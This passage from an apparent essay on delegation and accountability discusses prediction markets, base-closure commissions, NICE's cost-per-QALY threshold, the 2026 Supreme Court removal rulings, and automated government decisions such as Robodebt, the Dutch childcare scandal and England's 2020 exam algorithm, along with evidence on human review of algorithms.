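The traders who made that judgement face consequences, since those who paid too much lose money. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires people to justify their conduct to a forum, which traders do not do. Hanson, in his example of the chief executive, wants ordinary traders to be anonymous so that a junior employee can safely bet against the boss, while insiders must trade under their own names. He also sees an advantage in prices that come without reasons, because voters could then keep their comfortable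 illusions about why a policy passed.

Traders lose money on a mistaken bet only if the policy is adopted. Those who wrongly push down the price of a good policy get their money back if it is rejected.

In Optimism's contest, the forecasters gave 100,000 OP to a project whose measured deposits stayed at zero. The people who wrote the question and chose the measure are the ones to ask for an explanation, rather than the 430 forecasters. To their credit, they published the mistake themselves. They could also have changed the rules for the next round or dropped the idea.

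Parliament would have less discretion under Hanson's national version. It would define welfare and oversee its measurement, and courts should strike down a new definition that looks like a way to force through a particular policy. This would make the market much more like a trustee than an agent. Short of changing the constitution, a parliament that opposed the road charge would have to propose its repeal and wait for the market prices, as anyone else would.

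## What happens when elected politicians want the power back?

Legislatures have usually kept an easier way to take back the power they delegate than futarchy would allow. They can change a single decision, replace the people who decide, or rewrite or abolish the whole arrangement, and a statute can make one of these very hard while leaving another easy. For example, when Congress set up commissions to close military bases, it gave up almost all its power over individual bases but could let the whole system lapse by doing nothing.

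### All the bases or none

By the 1980s the US armed forces had far more bases than they needed. A 1977 law required environmental studies and notice to Congress before the Pentagon could close a large one. That gave local members time to organise, and almost no major base closed for a decade. Congress tried a commission in 1988 and then used this procedure from 1991:

1. The defense secretary proposes a list of closures, using published criteria that put military value first.
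2. An independent commission holds hearings, visits bases, and adds or removes names.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and may send it back once for changes.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution within 45 days rejecting the whole list.

Suppose there are 100 districts, and ten of them each have a base the country doesn't need. Closing a base saves taxpayers $10 million a year, or $0.1 million per district, but costs the host district $5 million in lost business. If Congress could vote on each base separately, a member could save the local one at a cost of $0.1 million to every other district. Colleagues would agree in return for a later favour, and all ten bases might survive. If Congress has to vote on the whole list, 90 districts gain $1 million each and ten lose $4 million each, so the closures pass easily. In 2005 the House voted down a resolution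 to reject that year's list of closures, 324 to 85.

The four rounds from 1988 to 1995 closed 97 major bases, and the 2005 round closed about two dozen more. The Pentagon puts the combined savings at roughly $12 billion a year. Congress's auditors have said that the savings are substantial but the figures are imprecise.

Politicians still found ways to intervene. In 1995 the commission voted to close two large air force repair depots, in California and Texas. President Clinton accepted the list but tried to keep the jobs by giving the work to private contractors on the same sites. Both states mattered in the 1996 election, and many Republicans concluded he had broken the bargain. Congress didn't allow another round until 2005.

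That round damaged the system further. The Pentagon used it to reorganise the forces as well as to shed property, and the cost rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35 billion. The commission had expected net savings of about $36 billion over 20 years, but the auditors later put them at about $10 billion. The Pentagon repeatedly asked for a new round, reporting that about a fifth of its capacity was surplus, but Congress refused and banned one in its annual defense laws. Members also had an obvious local reason to refuse, since a new round could put their bases on a list they couldn't amend.

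### The Medicare board that never met

Congress tried something similar with health spending in 2010. The Affordable Care Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, whose 15 expert members would be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If Medicare spending per person was forecast to grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary would then carry out the proposals unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere, a requirement that three-fifths of the Senate could vote to waive. The board could not ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so most of the savings would have come from payments to providers and drug plans.

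The act was also meant to protect the board from later politicians. It included a fast-track procedure for abolishing the board, but members of Congress could start it only in the first weeks of 2017, and abolition needed a three-fifths vote in both chambers.

Opponents said the board would ration care, and some called it a "death panel", although the statute forbade rationing. President Obama nominated no members, and nobody ever sat on it. The health secretary could have made the cuts in the board's place, but Medicare spending grew slowly and the forecasts never reached the level that would have required them. Congress abolished the board in February 2018 in an ordinary budget law, which it could do because one Congress can't stop the next from repealing a statute. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that repeal would cost $17.5 billion over ten years.

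The board's powers looked harder to take back than those of the base-closure commissions, but the board had much weaker political support. A list of bases to close hurts a few districts and leaves most members of Congress unaffected. The board threatened doctors, hospitals and drug companies in every district indefinitely, and Congress was already overriding Medicare's formula for doctors' fees to protect some of the same people. Since the board never made a proposal, we can't tell from its history whether its cuts would have been good.

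### The price of a year of healthy life

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service should pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state that people rate as half as good.

Suppose patients on the existing treatment live for two years at a quality of 0.5, which is 1 QALY. On a new drug they live for three years at 0.6, which is 1.8 QALYs. If the drug costs £25,600 more per patient, the cost per QALY is:

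£25,600 ÷ (1.8 − 1.0) = £32,000

For about two decades NICE generally approved medicines costing less than £20,000 per QALY, but wanted further reasons to approve those between £20,000 and £30,000 and a strong case for any above that. It would probably have rejected this drug unless the company cut the extra cost to £24,000. In 2010 it rejected sorafenib, which extended typical survival with advanced liver cancer by about three months in the main trial. Sorafenib cost around £52,000 per QALY after a discount, which NICE's committee thought too high even with the extra weight it could give to end-of-life treatments.

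Ministers didn't overrule NICE on sorafenib, but they soon paid for the drug another way. In 2011 the government launched the Cancer Drugs Fund, which covered cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. The fund had spent about £1.3 billion by 2016, when NICE took over the assessment of its drugs. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) found that only 18 of the 47 uses they examined had trial evidence of a statistically significant gain in survival. NICE approved sorafenib in 2017, after a further price cut.

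In 2025 ministers changed the threshold itself. President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported medicines and complaining that other rich countries paid too little for them. The drug company Merck had scrapped a £1 billion research centre in London, partly blaming the low value Britain placed on new medicines. On 1 December the British government announced an agreement with the United States that raised NICE's standard range to £25,000–£35,000. In return, the United States agreed to spare British medicines from the new tariffs for at least three years. NICE expected the change to let it approve three to five more medicines, or uses of medicines, a year.

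The health department also proposed regulations to let ministers direct NICE on the threshold, while NICE's committees would still judge each medicine. Ministers had already agreed the figures in the trade deal, so in practice they now set the threshold and NICE applies it. NICE had not fully controlled the threshold before either, because the government had promised drug companies in a 2018 pricing agreement that the range would stay the same.

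Inflation is a reasonable argument for the increase. British prices rose by more than 70% between 2004, when NICE set out the range in its methods guide, and 2025, so the threshold had lost much of its real value without anyone voting to lower it. But inflation doesn't show what the threshold should be. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gains one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends on existing care. If that is still roughly right, and the money comes from the existing budget, a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY displaces care worth about 2.7 QALYs for each QALY it provides. The patients who lose that care don't know they are the ones affected, whereas drug companies and patients waiting for a new drug can lobby for it.

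### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about a president's power to replace the people who run independent agencies. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A unanimous Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

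Six Supreme Court justices overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame, and that a president can't answer for officials he can't remove. Roberts considered it executive work when the FTC writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies for large penalties. He also denied that independence takes an agency out of politics, arguing that commissioners who are safe from the president tend to defer to Congress instead. In support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, one of the dissenting justices.

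In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of overturning an arrangement that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built together. She wrote that some decisions shouldn't depend on "who is disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". The Constitution has no clause on removing such officials, and she thought the Court should have left the matter to the elected branches. The ABA Journal quotes her prediction that "chaos will follow".

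The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove their members at will. The law firm DLA Piper has advised companies to expect enforcement priorities to shift more between administrations, and some decisions to stall when removals leave an agency with too few members to act.

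Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it thought they would be independent, and the ruling gives the president control of that power. Congress needed only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature to delegate it, but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because a president who wants to keep it can veto the bill.

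The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency publicly accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Trump called for her resignation within 30 minutes and announced five days later that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause".

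In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let Cook stay in office while her case continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected the government's claim that courts can't review the president's reasons. He set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise any misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates. The Court didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. She won at this stage because the president hadn't properly explained the evidence to her or given her a chance to answer it.

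Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that apparent mortgage fraud was sufficient cause to remove Cook, that the statute doesn't mention a hearing, and that the president may remove any executive officer at will. The other three dissenters objected mainly to how the Court had handled the case. Samuel Alito and Gorsuch thought the Court should have issued a brief order months earlier (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Amy Coney Barrett thought the lower court's order would stop Trump from removing Cook for mortgage fraud even if he gave her a hearing, though the majority read the order differently.

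The majority treated the Fed as an exception because the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also free of presidential control. Thomas replied that those banks had no government powers and didn't officially set monetary policy, whereas the Fed regulates much of the banking system. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in Cook's case, had asked in the other case why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The historical argument looks weak, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh offered a more practical one, that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could destabilise the economy. The evidence that inflation expectations are less stable under politically appointed governors partly supports him, but it doesn't explain why a nuclear safety regulator should have less protection.

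Trump soon tried again. On 7 August CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported that the White House had written to Cook that Trump was considering firing her over the same allegations. She replied on 26 August that there was "no legitimate basis for removal" (Irwin, 2026, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*). No court had yet considered whether the allegations were true (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*). Cook had not been given notice in 2025. Giving it this time may help Trump remove her lawfully, if the courts accept his reasons.

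### Easy to revoke or hard to revoke?

| Delegation | Changing one result | Replacing the people | Ending or rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure commissions | Congress must reject the whole list | New commission for each round | Congress can simply decline to authorise another round |
| Medicare board | Congress must find equal savings or win a three-fifths vote in the Senate | No members ever appointed | Congress used an ordinary law |
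| NICE | Ministers can fund a rejected drug separately | Ministers appoint the chair | Ministers now set the threshold in practice |
| FTC after *Slaughter* | President can threaten to fire commissioners | President, at will | Congress, probably over a veto |
| Federal Reserve after *Cook* | No direct power for the president | President, for cause and after notice | Congress, by statute |

The democratic case for easy revocation is strong. People who vote for a change of policy should get one, but an FTC commissioner's seven-year term can outlast the president who wins the election. Experts can also be wrong for a long time, and voters can't dismiss them. Some of their decisions aren't technical. Elected politicians, who also have to fund schools and hospitals, should decide how much England pays for an extra year of healthy life and whether it should pay more to protect its exports. NICE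 has no mandate to weigh a tariff against a cancer drug. And if Roberts is right that insulated officials answer to somebody less visible, protecting them may reduce accountability without removing politics.

The first argument for insulation is that elected politicians chose it. Congress passed the laws that protected commissioners and governors, and presidents signed them, so a president who ignores those limits is overriding an elected legislature. The power to dismiss officials can also influence them even if it is never used, because an official who can be fired for one unwelcome decision has a reason to avoid making it, and the public may never find out. Private citizens can be harmed too. Gorsuch voted with the majority in *Slaughter* but warned that a company out of favour with the White House could now face several agencies acting together. Insulation also protects people who can't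 lobby for themselves, such as the patients who lose care when the health service pays more for a new drug.

A rough calculation shows what the choice between easy and hard revocation depends on. Suppose a delegation with a sound mandate produces 10 units of benefit a year for ten years if politicians leave it alone, but only 5 a year if they can easily interfere. A mistaken mandate does 30 units of harm a year until somebody changes it, which takes one year if revocation is easy and the full ten if it is hard.

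| Chance that the mandate is mistaken | Expected value, hard to revoke | Expected value, easy to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 42 |
| 20% | 20 | 34 |

With these invented numbers, insulation is better only if the chance of a mistake is below about 16%. Insulation is therefore easier to justify for a goal that people have tested and broadly accept, such as low inflation, than for a new one, although even a good mandate can become a bad one as circumstances change.

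Congress can require a minimum number of members, or a vote from the minority party, before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests both as ways to limit a president's control after *Slaughter*, but notes that they could leave agencies unable to act quickly, or at all. An expiry date deals more directly with outdated mandates, because politicians have to decide again whether they want the arrangement. But it also favors anyone who prefers that nothing happens, which is how surplus military bases have stayed open since 2005.

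## Who answered when automated decisions harmed people, and did human review help?

People who get an automated letter about their benefits often don't know that a computer produced it or which rule it applied. This makes it harder for them to fight a decision than it is for a senator or a drug company that can find out how a public procedure works and hire lawyers. Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented case of the harm this can do, because a royal commission, two integrity bodies and the courts have spent years working out who did what.

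### A debt made from an average

Australia pays unemployment benefit each fortnight, based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income figures come from employers and often cover a whole year. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared those figures with the income people had declared to the benefits agency. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

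Suppose Mia earns $26,000 (in Australian dollars) from July to December, at $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing and claims benefit for 13 fortnights. In a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Mia correctly declares that she has no income. The software divides her $26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year:

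| January to June | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The agency could add a 10% penalty for failing to report income, which would bring Mia's bill to $6,435 even though she owes nothing. The error would not have happened if her employer had given the exact dates she worked, but employers only had to name the financial year.

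Many recipients were in a similar position. According to Austaxpolicy, about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. During the year about 500,000 people started receiving it and 325,000 stopped. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about income averaging in 2017. He later found in government data that almost nobody with earnings earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

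Before Robodebt, staff used averaging sparingly. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt the agency planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week.

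Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so it was predictable that the software would average most people's income by default. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

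### Who knew it was unlawful?

The Social Security Act bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The scheme's designers worked in a separate department, Human Services, which ran the payments. In February 2015 they sent ministers a memo saying that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan.

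Eleven days after he signed, a draft Cabinet paper no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way income was assessed would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March, as part of a package the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, didn't believe anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped, because the plan still included the same number of reviews and nearly the same savings. She found that Morrison didn't ask why the legal advice had reversed, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

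The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Morrison. Ministers treated a final Cabinet paper as the departments' settled advice, and the report accepted his evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency with the earlier memo. It found that some officials honestly believed automatic averaging was no different in principle from the occasional averaging of the past. If Morrison had asked, someone would probably have told him that the department now better understood how the plan complied with the law.

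The anti-corruption body was looking for dishonesty, and its finding on that may well be right. But the finding means a minister could take an unlawful scheme to Cabinet without personal fault, provided his officials assured him it was lawful.

### How the checks failed

In December 2016 and January 2017 the Australian media ran many stories about demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. One of Social Services' own lawyers wrote a new opinion for the department, which supported averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with the untrue explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report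 against their critics for the next two years.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several tribunal members set debts aside because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services complied in those cases but kept averaging everybody else's income. It didn't appeal, which could have produced a ruling for all cases. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. Only the government could change the procedure, and each successful appeal removed one of the people best placed to challenge it.

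An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, shortly before it settled a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato.

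### What Robodebt cost, and who paid

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. It paid about $112 million in compensation in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered how officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the claimants' lawyers appealed for more compensation. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page for claimants published by Services Australia, the renamed benefits agency.

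About 125,000 people registered for a share of the Robodebt settlement. Under the split proposed in a Federal Court of Australia notice (2025), $403.55 million would be available for their claims, or roughly $3,200 each on average. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that Robodebt affected about 450,000 people and cost the government more than $2.4 billion. It also reports that the judge thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

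The officials involved lost much less. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had run Human Services and accounted for 25 of the breaches. Both had already left, so their only sanctions were being named and having to disclose the finding, if asked, when seeking government work in the next five years. Only four of the 12 were still public servants. Their recommended penalties included reprimands, fines and demotions, and one of them retired before receiving any.

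The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption commission at first decided to take no action, but reversed that decision after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet paper, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

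Australia eventually got much of the explanation and questioning that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The Royal Commission alone heard 115 witnesses. But the consequences came so late that most of the people responsible had left the jobs in which they could have been punished.

### A whole year's childcare money

Dutch parents who used registered childcare could claim a benefit that covered most of the cost and had to pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't document €300 of her own contribution had to repay all €10,000. If officials also labelled her grossly negligent, she couldn't get an affordable payment plan.

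From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nobody told them why the model had given those applications high scores. The reviewers therefore had little information about the suspected problem beyond the score itself.

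The model helped decide whom the authority investigated, but not how much they had to repay. The repayment amounts came from a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. A model without the nationality variable would have been fairer, but the families it picked could still have been financially ruined over a missing receipt.

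A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public and called its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*. The tax authority, the courts and parliament could each have stopped the practice years earlier. The junior minister responsible for the tax authority resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000.

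### Grades for exams that nobody sat

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ministers directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the predictions. It took the school's grades from the previous three years, adjusted them for how the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned them in rank order. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry in those three years, its best chemistry pupil in 2020 was unlikely to get it.

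Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions because there were too few past results to use. Those predictions were generally generous, and small classes are more common in private schools. On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades, which universities use to choose students, came out lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and four days later the government gave everyone the higher of the two grades.

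The algorithm had more or less met ministers' goal. Under it, the share of A-level grades at A or A* would have risen from about 25% to 28%, but after the reversal it was about 38%. There was no way, however, to find out how a particular pupil would have done in an exam that never took place. Pupils who thought their result was wrong had to appeal through their school, mainly on the ground that the data were wrong or unrepresentative, and couldn't challenge the teacher's academic judgement in ranking them.

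Ofqual's leaders and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had to explain themselves to members of parliament. Ofqual's chief resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job. Williamson stayed in his post for another year. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

Britain corrected its exam grades in four days, while Australia took almost three years after the first wave of press stories to correct Robodebt. The exam results reached hundreds of thousands of families on the same morning, and pupils could compare their grades. Robodebt's letters went out week by week to people who often assumed that the debt was their own fault. Correcting the grades also cost the Treasury little, while abandoning Robodebt meant the Australian government had to give up savings it had already counted.

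### Was the algorithm to blame?

| Case | Fault in the calculation | Fault in the law and the officials around it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread yearly income evenly; sometimes counted the same earnings twice | No legal basis for averaging; recipients had to disprove the debt; officials misled the Ombudsman |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Treated nationality as a sign of risk | Parents had to repay everything after a small lapse; courts accepted this |
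| English exam grades | Tied pupils to their school's past results; favoured small classes | Ministers put stable national results first; narrow grounds for appeal |

Robodebt's central calculation was a division that any clerk could do by hand, as staff did when they raised debts in the 2015 pilot. Automation let the department repeat the error without paying an officer to examine each file. If it had needed to pay for that, it would never have attempted 866,857 reviews.

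More sophisticated software would not have fixed the legal problem, and the bug that duplicated people's earnings was a separate failure that ordinary testing could have caught. The exam algorithm is the clearest case of a statistical method causing harm. But teachers' predictions, the alternative, were inflated, and different pupils would have lost university places if the government had used them from the start.

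### The case for algorithms: who should get bail?

These scandals are a biased sample, because algorithms that work don't prompt inquiries. The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms concerns American judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

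By one estimate, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. Either gain was possible while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

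Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. Kleinberg and his colleagues inferred it from the behaviour of released defendants who looked the same in the records. But a judge may have jailed one defendant and released a seemingly identical one because of something the records don't show, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

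The researchers checked their results by comparing lenient and strict judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 15 of those miss court, while strict judges release 80 and 12 miss court. The algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. Because all 90 were released, we know which of them missed court. If seven of the ten did, only eight of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with the strict judges' 12. The algorithm beat the judges in comparisons of this kind, so it is hard to explain the whole result by information that only the judges had.

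The check covers only the step from lenient to strict, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom every judge would jail, which matters for the 41.9% figure. Judges may also reasonably care about other things, such as a defendant's children. The estimates assume that the algorithm makes the decision, but courts that use such scores almost always leave the decision to the judge.

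### What happens when judges get the score

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that pretrial releases rose only slightly and that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial went up a little. These results fell far short of the gain that Kleinberg's simulation suggested was possible, though Kentucky's score was also a much simpler tool.

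Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. Young defendants tend to score as high risk because youth is a good predictor of reoffending. Many judges consider youth a reason for mercy, so they set the score aside. They were pursuing a goal that the scores didn't reflect, so this was hardly a failure of human review.

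In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined the quality of judges' overrides. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Abolishing overrides would lose the skill of that minority, but a court that trusts all its judges to override gets only their average performance.

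*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) is more encouraging. It examines child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take phone calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show wrong scores for some families. The paper compares the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

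These screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence to compare with the score. They also cared about the outcome the score was meant to predict. The Dutch officials received a high score with no explanation. Robodebt's compliance officers knew how to check a file but were instructed to send people back to the website. The Allegheny result shows that reviewers can sometimes catch errors if they have independent information and enough time to use it. It comes from one county and one accidental fault, so it doesn't show that reviewers usually will.

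### Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments nevertheless rely on human review as the main safeguard. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff be able to override the algorithm, and some required the human role to be "meaningful".

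Green argues that most people can't do the job these policies give them. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output despite evidence against it. They also override good advice, often in ways that favour some groups over others. Explaining how the algorithm reached its output doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust it more when it is wrong. Worse, a rule requiring human oversight can make a bad algorithm look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor blame the person who signed off.

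In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology and its makers, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but brought no criminal charges against Uber.

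The public scandals only partly fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone. Australian investigators mostly blamed senior officials and credited front-line staff who had raised concerns. In England the civil servants lost their jobs before the minister did, but they were heads of their organisations, not the clerks nearest to the computer. Robodebt's recipients were perhaps closer to a crumple zone than any official, because the system treated its own error as their failure to supply payslips.

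Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review the justification and could refuse approval. If Australian officials had needed to defend averaging in public in 2015, welfare groups and lawyers could have spotted the problem within days. Cabinet approved the plan largely because the paper it was given didn't mention averaging.

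But advance review doesn't guarantee a good result. Ofqual consulted the public in April 2020 about how it would calculate grades, and still had to withdraw them in August. Officials who were willing to mislead an Ombudsman might also have written a misleading justification, so reviewers would need the power to demand documents. Green's proposal would also delay good algorithms, which is a serious drawback if the bail estimates are even roughly right.

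### The law at the end of 2026

European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example where a statute authorises the decision, but they require safeguards, which can include the right to have a human step in. A company could try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve the result of a software-generated score and then arguing that a human had decided.

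The EU's Court of Justice partly closed a gap in responsibility for automated decisions on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring firm. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An adviser whose advice people nearly always follow may therefore count in law as the one who decides. National courts have to judge from the facts whether the reliance is strong enough.

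Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for benefits, policing and exams, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although awareness may not reduce it much. The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

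Australia has been slower to act than its experience with Robodebt might suggest. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. For *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint statement from July 2026, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, and five other ministers were still promising to "develop a framework".

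Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as Australia's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government.

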